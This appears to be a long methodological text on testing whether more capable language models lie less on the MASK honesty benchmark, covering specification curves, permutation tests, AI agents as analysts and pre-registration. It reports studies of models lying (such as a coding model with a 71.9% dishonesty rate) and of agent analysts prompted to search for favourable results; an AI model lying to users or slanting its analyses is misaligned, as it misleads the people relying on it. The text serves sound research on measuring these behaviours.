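Developers' own reports from 2026 are scattered. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The most capable of the three scored highest, but according to the summary, the two 4.6 models did worse than earlier ones. The top models also have little room to improve on this benchmark. The best score on the leaderboard was 96.1% in September 2025 and is 96.3% in the current version, Scale Labs' *MASK*.

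Not every new model has a near-perfect honesty score. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 forum post, reports that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit in the company's own risk framework. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern for a model meant for coding.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a result for "MASK-Rectified", which appears from its name to be a modified test. SpaceXAI also corrected the MASK result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication, so an analyst who copied the original score would now have the wrong number.

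### A reanalysis that could separate the explanations

The leaderboard publishes only 1 − P(Lie), so recalculating the forum post's correlations under another rule would require running the models again. An analyst could do this with Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation, using the same questions, judge and settings for the paper's models and the leaderboard's. According to the replication project, an earlier version of this implementation tested beliefs more strictly than the paper did. The developers have since fixed this, but an analyst should still record the version, because a stricter test leaves more models without beliefs and so raises their honesty scores.

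For every response, the analyst would record one of four outcomes: honest, lie, evasive, or no consistent belief. Keeping the last two apart would show how much each contributes to the high scores of weak models. The analyst would also need compute estimates and scores on all three capability benchmarks for as many of the models as possible. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the reanalysis should find if it is right |
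|---|---|
| Weak models score well because they lack beliefs | The negative correlation in the paper's panel disappears on questions where all the compared models have a belief |
| The forum post left out weak models | Adding them turns its positive correlations negative, or nearly so |
| Compute and benchmark scores measure different things | In the same models, honesty correlates negatively with compute and positively with benchmark scores |
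| Some developers train for honesty | The correlation is positive between developers and close to zero within them |
| The prompts target models from 2024 | The correlation changes when contributors write prompts without testing them on a model |

More than one explanation may be right, so the analyst should change one choice at a time before combining the changes. Comparing models only on questions where all of them have a belief also answers the objection in MASK to dropping different questions for each model. Including the smallest models would leave few questions to compare, since Llama 3.2 1B gave an honest or lying response only 27% of the time. A statistical model that estimates a separate lying rate for each question could still use the rest of the data.

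Three panels (the paper's, the post's and both together), four capability variables, three scoring rules and two coefficients would give 72 estimates. Sorting them into a specification curve would show which choices change the sign.

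## Running every defensible analysis

The 72 estimates proposed for the MASK data are a small example of a method social scientists have used for about ten years. The analyst runs every defensible specification instead of picking one, and checks how the result changes between them.

Steegen et al. (2016) named this approach "multiverse analysis" and tried it on two published studies of fertility and attitudes, with 275 and 502 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. To analyze the questionnaires, they had to decide which days were fertile, how to predict the next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. collected alternatives for these decisions, taking them from the original researchers' earlier papers where possible.

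For the first study, the alternatives made 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by one measure of cycle length but predicted their next period from another. The published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave one below 0.05. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05.

For attitudes to social issues, the result depended mostly on how the analysis classified women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when these women counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer questionnaire would have removed this choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse. Recording evasions and missing beliefs separately,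 as proposed for MASK, would do the same for a study of honesty.

### From a multiverse to a curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) proposed a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. They sort the estimates from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve. A grid below the curve marks which options produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the negative estimates share a scoring rule. They applied the method to three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

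Steegen et al. varied only how researchers prepare the data, though they suggested extending the method to statistical models. They showed p-values in histograms and grids, and set no threshold for calling a result robust. Simonsohn and colleagues varied the whole specification and added a joint test of all the estimates. FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis* gives the display and the use of statistical inference as the main differences between the two methods.

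Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values as a first step for anyone who wants a single number. The average is the expected p-value of a study that picks its specification at random. It isn't itself a valid p-value, because when there is no real effect, it could fall below 0.05 in up to 10% of studies, depending on how the specifications overlap.

Large specification curves are hard to read. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications for one of the three findings, a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They plotted only 250 of the specifications, 50 from the extremes and 200 at random, according to *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026). The claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

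For either method, the analyst works through six steps:

1. Write down the question, including which models it concerns and what the trait means.
2. List the choices and the defensible options for each.
3. Remove specifications that answer another question or are invalid. The *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) gives three criteria for keeping one: it should fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another.
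4. Run the rest and keep a record of any that fail. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that published reports usually omit such failures.
5. Plot the sorted estimates above the choices.
6. Find the choice that moves the result most.

### A grid of 288 specifications

Suppose an analyst uses the 27 models of the running example to test whether more capable models are more honest. Three scoring rules, four ways to build the capability score, three panels, four sets of controls and two coefficients make 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 specifications. The table gives the average correlation under each option. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the effects of the choices are additive.

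| Choice | Options and average correlation | Gap between highest and lowest | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined questions | Count as honest 0.31; left out 0.21; count as not honest −0.19 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Controls | None 0.23; release date 0.09; family 0.07; both 0.05 | 0.18 | 9% |
| Panel | All 27 models 0.16; the 23 that can follow the answer format 0.11; at most three per family 0.06 | 0.10 | 3% |
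| Capability score | Average 0.12; first principal component 0.12; item response theory 0.12; single factor 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Coefficient | Pearson 0.12; Spearman 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The whole curve runs from −0.34 to 0.50. The running example's 0.50 comes from counting declined questions as honest, averaging the capability benchmarks, including all 27 models, using no control variables and using Pearson's coefficient. No other specification gives a higher value and only two match it, which a reader who saw only that analysis could not know.

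The choice of scoring rule affects the correlation far more than any other analysis choice. All 192 specifications under the first two rules give a positive correlation, and none of the 96 under the third does. Not lying and telling the truth when asked are different traits, so this disagreement between the rules doesn't show that the result is fragile.

The controls raise a similar problem. A buyer choosing between models wants the correlation without controls, while a developer asking about the effect of capability needs to remove confounders and may reasonably be unsure which set of controls does this best. If both are interested in lying, they should keep different parts of the grid:

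| | Do more capable models on the market lie less? | Would making a model more capable make it lie less? |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 288 | 288 |
| Without the rule that counts declined questions as not honest | 192 | 192 |
| With suitable controls | 48 (none) | 144 (date, family or both) |
| Without the principal component, a near-duplicate of the average | 36 | 108 |
| Range of estimates | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
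| Average estimate | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The average over all 288 analyses is 0.11, which does not estimate the answer to either question. Most of the spread in the full curve came from combining analyses of different questions.

### Why 288 estimates are not 288 pieces of evidence

All the specifications draw on the same 27 models, and most reuse the same answers. If the panel happens to contain a few unusually honest strong models, nearly every estimate goes up. Suppose the sampling errors of any two specifications correlate at *ρ* = 0.8. The average of *K* estimates then contains as much information as this many independent ones:

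$$ \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{288}{1+287 \times 0.8} \approx 1.25 $$

Averaging the running example's 288 estimates reduces the standard error only from 0.204 to 0.18 on Fisher's scale, whereas averaging 288 independent estimates would reduce it to 0.012. Adding another thousand specifications to the example would make almost no difference.

Agreement between the specifications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they overlap. With the same overlap and no real link between capability and honesty, all 288 estimates would have the same sign about 16% of the time, and more than half would be significant in the same direction about 3% of the time. Neither would happen in practice if the estimates were independent.

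### The joint permutation test

Simonsohn and colleagues deal with the overlap by testing the whole curve at once. The website Method Atlas outlines the procedure, which for the 36 specifications about models on the market would look like this:

1. Choose a summary of the curve before running anything, such as the median estimate.
2. Calculate it from the real data. Here it is 0.38.
3. Shuffle the honesty results among the models. Each model keeps its own capability scores but receives another model's honesty results. Its results under the different scoring rules move together, so they overlap as much as before.
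4. Run all 36 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the median again.
5. Repeat the shuffling and the analysis 999 times.
6. Count the shuffles with a median at least as far from zero as 0.38, add 1 for the real data and divide by 1,000. If there are 35 such shuffles, the p-value is 0.036.

The shuffled curves show what results the specifications produce when there is no true association. Software documentation on R-universe includes a plot of the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of these curves alongside the observed curve, so readers can see where the observed curve differs from the shuffled ones.

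Free shuffling assumes that any model could equally well have had any other model's honesty results. Model families break this assumption. If every model in a family is honest because of a shared training recipe, shuffling scatters the family's scores across the panel, and the shuffled medians vary too little. For the families of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2 models considered earlier, the design effect was 3.70, so the shuffled medians should vary about 1.9 times as much. Roughly correcting for this would raise the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.28.

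The analyst could swap whole families instead. Five families of equal size can be arranged in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/120. Families of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2 can't be swapped at all, because no two have the same size. Shuffling only within these families allows about 99 trillion arrangements, but it only tests whether the more capable members of a family are more honest. To compare models from different developers, the analyst again needs more families.

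Miao and colleagues faced the same problem when they scrambled the data for their immigration study. Everyone surveyed in a given country and year shared the same immigration figures, so the researchers shuffled those figures across about 107 combinations of country and survey wave and left the roughly 152,000 respondents in their groups.

Controls require another change to the shuffling. Suppose capability and honesty correlate 0.64, as in the earlier example, only because release date affects both. Free shuffling also removes the link between honesty and date, so the shuffled curves centre on zero, and the analyst may mistake the effect of date for an effect of capability.

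To avoid this, the analyst predicts each model's honesty from the controls and shuffles only the residuals. Adding the shuffled residuals back to the predictions gives new honesty scores that still depend on release date but have no further link with capability. If the controls include family, the analyst should shuffle residuals only within families. When the grid contains several sets of controls, the analyst can use the fullest set for every shuffle or run a separate test for each set. The method is approximate, and it can't correct for a confounder missing from the data.

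### Reading the curve

Results are most reassuring when the estimate keeps the same sign in every analysis and the joint test supports it. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including the search terms, the statistical model and the measure of a country's distance from China. All 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. Those six decisions therefore can't explain the result, but a problem with the 2019 news data, which every combination used, still could. Similarly, a positive correlation in all 36 specifications could still come from one faulty honesty benchmark.

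In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller check of this kind on a ranking of 13 models by their average score across nine metrics on financial tasks. They left out each metric in turn, used the median instead of the mean, and tried two other weightings of the metrics computed by a program against those scored by a language-model judge. Kendall's *τ* with the original ranking never fell below 0.974, and the top three models stayed the same.

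Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.974 means that one pair changed places. When the researchers used the median or changed the balance, that pair was DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, whose overall scores were 0.585 and 0.589. The ranking is very stable, but this was a fairly easy test because the 13 models' scores ran from 0.412 to 0.788, and most reasonable weightings would preserve such large gaps. Cao and colleagues also tried a different judge, and only two adjacent pairs swapped places. However, they changed one thing at a time, while a full grid would also have combined a new judge with new weights.

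Sometimes one choice splits the curve into two groups of estimates, as the scoring rule does in the invented grid. A median or average is then misleading, because it may fall between them and describe neither. The analyst should report the groups separately and say which option suits the question. If nothing favours either option, the analyst should conclude that the answer depends on a choice nobody can yet justify. The best next step is then to improve the measurement.

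A split can also depend on two choices together. Suppose dropping small models changes the correlation only when declined questions count as honest. The average for each option would understate this change because it covers both scoring rules. Linde, Sun and Chan developed IPMAN to find such combinations. It arranges the choices in a decision tree and prunes the branches that matter least, so the plot stays readable with thousands of specifications.

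A relationship can exist even when the estimates scatter around zero. When their sampling errors correlate 0.8, chance alone would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.09 around their common centre (0.204 × √0.2). A curve from −0.15 to 0.15 is therefore no evidence that the analysis choices matter. It also can't exclude a moderate relationship, because the centre has a standard error of 0.18 and a true correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 would be compatible with it. A curve from −0.6 to 0.6 would be much wider than chance predicts, and the average estimate for each option should help to explain why.

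### Letting AI agents choose the specifications

A grid contains only the options that its author thought of. In three studies from 2026, AI agents proposed the analyses instead.

Miao and colleagues collected all the analyses their agents had tried on the immigration question, and added agents with no stated belief. The agents fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed quality control and the AI review. In 71% of these, more immigration went with less support for the welfare state, and the median estimate was −0.0017. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. After adjustment for the other choices, specifications that used the stock of immigrants had about a ninth of the odds of a positive estimate, while those that used migration flows had about five times the odds.

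The choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the choice of survey respondents. The central 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, while the confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average.

Miao and colleagues also propose an *m*-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. It is twice the share of specifications whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. In the full invented grid, 3 of 288 specifications reach 0.50, so the *m*-value of the running example is 2 × 3/288, or about 0.02. Among the 36 that fit the question about models on the market, 2 reach 0.50, so the *m*-value is 0.11. The *m*-value depends heavily on which specifications are included in the comparison.

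When the researchers applied this measure to 897 specifications from 42 human teams, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from typical draws. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers interpret this as substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but the human teams could also have had different habits, since about 20% of their specifications used model types the agents never tried. The reference set also depends on the prompts and the agents, although rebuilding it with another company's agent produced almost the same ranking of the human results (a Spearman correlation of 0.93).

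In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents test three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. They used four language models and five personas, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that explicitly encouraged a search for favourable results. All agents had to estimate the same quantity, so their disagreements don't come from answering different questions.

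An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the persona urged to search than with the most sceptical persona, depending on the dataset. For the television question, even the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive.

Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. This seems to conflict with the divergence that Miao and colleagues found. The difference may be because their agents each fitted 100 models before reporting one, which gave beliefs many more chances to influence the result. Another concern in the study by Bertran and colleagues is that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 57% of runs from the persona urged to search but only 23% from the neutral one, so the surviving runs may not be comparable.

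*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) began with a pilot in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. When the agents tested whether trading volume had grown, the choice to measure it in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation between them. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing every agent the five best-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents copied them.

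In their main study, one agent listed the possible analysis choices in a published paper, and another judged which were valid before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran the valid combinations, and a fourth checked the work. Across ten papers from a management journal, this produced 1,755 estimates and cost tens of dollars per paper. Depending on the paper, 22% to 100% of the estimates kept the published sign, and 0% to 78% were also statistically significant. In one paper, 95% of the estimates kept the sign, but only 3% were significant after the agents properly grouped related observations. Analysts comparing language models should similarly group models from the same family.

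In those significance figures, a p-value that rises from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a failure, and part of the drop comes from the stricter tests the agents chose. Gao and Xiao withhold the names of the papers to protect their authors, so outsiders can't easily check whether the agents judged validity well. Ten papers from one journal can't show how common fragile results are elsewhere.

None of these three studies uses agents to analyze correlations across language models, although Miao and colleagues note that their method could cover the choice of benchmarks and metrics. The agents would need the models' answers to individual questions, not just a table of final scores.

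### Does a wide spread mean a fragile result?

Linde, Sun and Chan describe a dispute over a 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications on questions from political science. They counted how many estimates were significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in the field lacked robustness. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified and some violated the assumptions of regression analysis. After she removed most of these, the estimates became more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas responded that their method lets researchers assess sensitivity openly and identify which decisions matter most.

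This response defends a use of the method other than the original count. Learning that one assumption changes a result is useful even if the assumption is wrong, because researchers then know what to settle. The count treats every specification as equally good, so each bad one makes the finding look less reliable. Linde, Sun and Chan favour interpreting estimates together with the choices behind them. They cite a review by Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses put little weight on individual specifications.

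Even after filtering, the share of specifications with a given result is not a probability, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides each choice. In the invented grid, a third of the specifications give no positive correlation, all of them under the rule that counts declined questions as not honest. If the analyst added two minor variants of that rule, the share would rise to 60% without any new information about the models. A density plot makes it especially easy to mistake the share for a probability, because the peak looks like the most likely answer.

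Filtering can also mislead, because an analyst who sees the estimates first can find a respectable objection to almost any specification with an unwelcome result. Steegen et al. accept that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective. They advise including every plausible option, not only the most plausible ones, but consider variation uninformative when one option is clearly right. Judging validity before running anything, as Gao and Xiao's agents did, can address both Auspurg's objection and the worry about selective filtering. Choosing the grid also involves analytic flexibility, so Linde and colleagues recommend registering the most important combinations in advance. Analysts can still run the specifications they exclude and publish those estimates separately, with the reasons for leaving them out.

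## Fixing the analysis in advance

In pre-registration, a researcher makes a dated public record of the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the relevant data. Linde and colleagues recommend pre-registering a grid, but the method also works for a single analysis.

Pre-registration lets readers distinguish predictions from patterns the analyst found in the data. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it turns *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)) into *T*(*y*; *φ*), because the analysis choices *φ* no longer depend on the data *y*. The analyst can still explore the data, but has to label any resulting findings as exploratory.

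Registering an analysis in advance can't make a poor analysis valid. An analyst could register 1 − P(Lie) as the honesty score, follow the plan exactly, and still reward weak models for having no beliefs. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) warn that a researcher can register a metric that is a poor proxy for success in real use.

### Registrations, registered reports and internal plans

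In an ordinary registration, a third party such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted date-stamps the plan. Nobody reviews the plan, and the researcher can keep it private for a time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), for example, gives the minute at which OSF registered the plan for its fourth study, the date the embargo ends, and a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits it.

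A registered report adds peer review. Reviewers accept or reject the plan before any results exist, so a null result can't prevent publication. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried this format under the name "pre-registration". According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, reviewers would assess the arguments and the experimental design instead of comparing numbers. The proceedings contain 23 papers for 2020, according to PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, and three for 2021, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*. Judging by the titles, none correlates scores across language models. As of late 2025, AI venues did not require pre-registration, though *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that they should.

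An internal analysis plan is a dated file that the researchers keep themselves. Some papers also call this pre-registration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the word for local files with timestamps and hashes, and states that no third party holds them. Such a plan still constrains the researchers, but outsiders have to trust the date. A hash proves that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but only an outside party can confirm when that was.

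### Four ways to deal with public scores

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet, but benchmark scores are often public for months before anyone plans a correlation. An analyst who has read the MASK leaderboard already knows that Claude models score high and can guess which panels will give a positive result, so registering the plan just before computing the coefficient would be worth very little.

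Analysts should at least disclose which results they have already seen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered on OSF with a foreknowledge statement disclosing that the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. There are four remedies beyond disclosure, and each has a weakness.

Researchers can't tune an analysis to a model that doesn't exist yet, so they can guard against tuning by preregistering the analysis for an unreleased model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested this idea for language models used to label data. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no real effect. In one, the models had to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans. In the other, the models had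 to pick the day on which a person ate fewer calories from two consecutive days, and the second day was lower about half the time. A configuration "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

The next released model did not reproduce the false effect in 17 of 23 cases in the review task and 32 of 44 in the calorie task. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment. Seven configurations had produced the false effect with the last model released before the registration, and only one of them also produced it with the first eligible model released afterward.

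The published results also show that testing on a new model doesn't rule out every hack. In the calorie task, hacks carried over 27% of the time, but the base rate was almost as high, with 24% of all usable results reaching the threshold, so most of those hacks were probably luck or a quirk of one model. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time against a base rate of 12%, which suggests that some prompts mislead several models in the same way.

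Waiting for a newer model is not enough without also committing to a plan. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search would have found it.

Testing whether a correlation holds requires many new models. With *r* = 0.50, predicting a model's honesty from its capability leaves a typical error 87% as large as the error from guessing the average, so a single release provides almost no evidence. The 20 models in the experiment came from four developers over 293 days, and at that pace a new panel of 27 models would take more than a year. Including more developers would be faster, since the survey of release announcements described earlier counted 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025. New releases may also cover a narrower range of capability than the original panel, which would weaken the expected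 correlation.

**Collecting new scores on a fixed panel.** The analyst can freeze the code and then run the same models on new questions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports a similar design, with a measurement developed on a pilot set of simulated respondents and repeated on a new set. The new values were within 0.02 of the pilot values, and the main registered hypothesis failed. In *Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol, every model takes the whole test twice, and a hypothesis counts as supported for a model only if both runs support it.

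New questions protect against a lucky set of questions, but not against an unusual set of models. If capability and honesty happen to correlate at 0.50 in these 27 models but are unrelated in general, scores on new questions will give roughly 0.50 again. *Qistas* avoids the problem by making no claim about models in general. Cross-model analysts usually want to make such a claim, and they could add older models that nobody has yet run on the benchmark. Similarly, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) computed some predictions from features of single models before obtaining any cross-model score for the models it was adding, and it lists every registered prediction that failed.

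**Hiding the outcome.** Hofman and colleagues gave participants in a small study a dataset with shuffled outcome columns. The participants could check for missing values and odd distributions, but they couldn't see what predicted the outcome. A cross-model analyst could ask a colleague to shuffle the honesty results among the models. The analyst would then write and debug all the code on the shuffled table, and freeze the code before receiving the real results.

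This takes little work and needs no new models, but it fails if the analyst already remembers the scores or can look them up. Hiding only the model names is even weaker, because a model that scores 95% on MASK when most others score around 50% is easy to recognise.

The analyst can try anything on half of the model families and then run one fixed analysis on the rest. With a small panel, this makes a real correlation much harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.50, a test on 27 unrelated models has about a 77% chance of producing a significant result, while a test on 14 has only about a 44% chance.

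The families may also differ, so a pattern that is real in one could fail to hold in the next. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) covers 41 models from 12 organisations. Within organisations, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for one kind of safety and +0.26 for another.

In the running example, the analyst has already seen the 27 models' results, so the most convincing design is to debug the code on shuffled data and then run the test on newly released models.

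### A draft registration

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do more capable chat models on the market lie less? |
| Already seen | All results for the original 27 models, including the correlation of 0.50, and three trial versions of the judge's prompt. No scores for any eligible model. |
| Panel | Chat models that first appear on a named hosting service between 1 December 2026 and 30 November 2027. The first three from each developer. |
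| Scoring rule | Share of 500 unpublished questions on which the model doesn't lie, according to a named judge. Declining counts as not lying, because the question is about lies. |
| Capability score | Average of standardised scores on four named benchmarks, none of which tests honesty |
| Controls | None, because buyers choose among models as they are. A secondary analysis controls for release date, because training practices that affect both traits may change during the year. |
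| Coefficient | Pearson, to match the original result, with a 95% interval from a cluster bootstrap that resamples developers |
| Smallest correlation of interest | 0.30 in either direction, where capability accounts for 9% of the variance in honesty |
| Exclusions | Models with unreadable answers to more than 10% of questions after one retry. With fewer than ten developers, the analyst describes the data and makes no claim. |
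| Claim if the whole interval lies between −0.30 and 0.30 | "Any link is too weak to matter." |
| Otherwise, if the interval is entirely above 0 | "More capable models on the market lie less." |
| Otherwise, if it is entirely below 0 | "More capable models on the market lie more." |
| Otherwise | "The data don't settle the question." |

The full registration would attach the materials Vaccaro (2026) recommends in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*: every prompt word for word, exact model versions, the judge's prompt and the rule for refused or malformed answers. She also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots. Someone who tested fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but could have picked the one that gave the expected result.

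Writing the claims down in advance also lets the analyst check, before collecting data, which ones the panel can support. Suppose 15 developers release three eligible models each. If models from the same developer resemble one another as much as in the earlier example, the 45 models carry about as much information as 25 unrelated ones. If the true correlation were 0.50, the interval would have roughly a 73% chance of lying entirely above zero. But even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have an interval of about −0.40 to 0.40, so the analyst could never conclude that a link is too weak to matter. That conclusion requires a larger panel, one that carries as much information as at least 44 unrelated models.

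*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) went further. Before scoring the test data, it fixed a direction and a numerical range for its main claims and included replacement text for each possible failure. Nine of the 13 outcomes were exactly as predicted.

### Registering a grid

An analyst who can't justify choosing one specification over the others can register several. For the draft above, two scoring rules, three capability scores, two panels (with and without models that struggle with the answer format) and two coefficients give 24 specifications. In the registration, the analyst lists them, explains why others were left out, and commits to publishing all 24 estimates.

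The plan also has to specify which results across the grid would support a claim. The analyst could take the direction of the correlation from the median estimate and require a p-value below 0.05 from the joint permutation test. Most developers would contribute three models, so the test could shuffle the honesty results by swapping them between whole developers. This was impossible in the original panel because its model families differed in size.

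Without such a rule, an analyst who registers a grid can still emphasise whichever estimate looks best, and the estimates can differ widely. Vaccaro ran 2,430 specifications to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different developers that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

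### When the plan has to change

Plans go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a benchmark with broken questions or a hosting company that withdraws a model. A workable rule has three parts:

- The analyst never edits the registered plan. A dated amendment states what changed, why, and which results the analyst had seen by then.
- If the original analysis is still possible, the analyst reports it next to the changed one.
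- A change made after seeing the relevant results makes the new analysis exploratory.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) follows the first part strictly. Even if the researchers find a flaw in a criterion, they keep the original file as the reference for the experiments they ran under it.

Amendments can come late without doing harm. When the *Qistas* team registered its test, it had not finished the scoring rubric for one part. It plans to collect and archive the models' answers, then register the rubric as a dated amendment before scoring any of those answers. A registration can also permit specific changes from the start. The registration for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* allowed one change of hardware before a certain stage, and the researchers made that change.

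Hofman and colleagues propose registering predictive modelling studies in two stages, which allows for changes along the way. Before training any model, the researcher registers the question, variables, data and measure of success. After training but before touching the test data, the researcher registers the final method and reports any changes to the earlier answers. This suits an analyst who explores on some model families and tests on others. The analyst would register the question, the definition of honesty and the split between families in the first stage, and the final scoring code in the second.

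Six PhD students tried the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing possibilities. During training, one came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When interviewers asked what the students would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Evidently, people don't learn from the form alone why they should use the test data only once.

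### Evidence that registration helps

A short search found no registered study of capability and honesty across language models. The only registered cross-model correlation it found is a secondary result in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a medical benchmark that tests whether models leave out more safety-critical information when a patient asks than when a doctor does. Gringras had predicted that this gap would grow steadily with the amount of safety training. The Spearman correlation across five models was 0.10. With five models, only a perfect rank correlation would have been significant in a two-sided test, and Gringras acknowledges that the test was underpowered.

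The same study shows the value of registering an exclusion rule. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions. Its gap is negative if those empty answers count as the worst possible omissions, and +0.41 if they are excluded. Excluding them after seeing the results would look suspicious, but Gringras had registered the exclusion beforehand. He did depart from the plan by using pilot data he had said he would leave out, which he reports as a deviation.

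The evidence from other sciences that pre-registration helps is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. She also cites three comparisons in which pre-registered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This pattern would be expected if registration reduces selective analysis and reporting. But researchers choose whether to register, and Hofman and colleagues point out that those who do may have been more careful to begin with. Researchers who register may also study different questions.

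The registered evaluations of language models described here are too few to show how often researchers break their plans. At least two report a departure, including *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, which missed its registered target for agreement between judges. Undisclosed departures are harder to find because someone has to compare the paper with the plan. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this comparison. Automatic enforcement can also fail. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that nothing in the project had activated the program written to enforce its rules, and that there was no evidence the program had ever run.

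Researchers can also cheat despite registration, for example by privately registering many plans and publishing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. The main advantage of registered reports is that they require null results to be published, which neither of these measures does.

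### Do new models make plans obsolete?

The most common practical objection to fixing the analysis in advance is that language models change too quickly. A plan that names today's models may be out of date before the analyst finishes, and a developer may withdraw a model or update it without notice during the analysis.

Analysts can register rules for choosing models instead of a list of names. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies, such as a price limit, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of invalid answers. The plan should also cover entirely new model families and withdrawn models. The delay is short for a study that needs only one new model, with a median wait of about ten days in their data. To account for silent updates, Vaccaro suggests recording the version and access date of every model.

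An analysis plan can't cover every case. One written before models had optional thinking modes wouldn't have specified which mode to test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score differed by 10 points between the two. The analyst would have to amend the plan before scoring any model with the new feature. This is a nuisance, but an analyst without a registered plan has to make the same choice, often after seeing the scores. And if a correlation would disappear with the next year's models, a study that tests it on those models is more useful than one that finishes before they are released.

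## Reporting the result and judging a published one

A reader who doubts a published correlation usually wants to recompute it with one choice changed, such as the scoring rule or the set of models. Whether they can depends on what the researchers released.

### What to release

| Release | What others can then do |
|---|---|
| Every model's score on every benchmark | Recompute the correlation with other weights, models or coefficients |
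| Right or wrong on each question | Estimate reliability and the uncertainty from the choice of questions |
| Exact model version, hosting company, settings and run date | Work out why a later run gives different scores |
| Harness, prompts, saved answers, and the judge's version and prompt | Score the same answers with another rule or judge |
| Missing scores, with the reason for each | Fill the gaps with the best and worst possible values |
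| Excluded models, with reasons and scores | Put them back |
| Family labels | Leave out one family at a time, or compare models within families |
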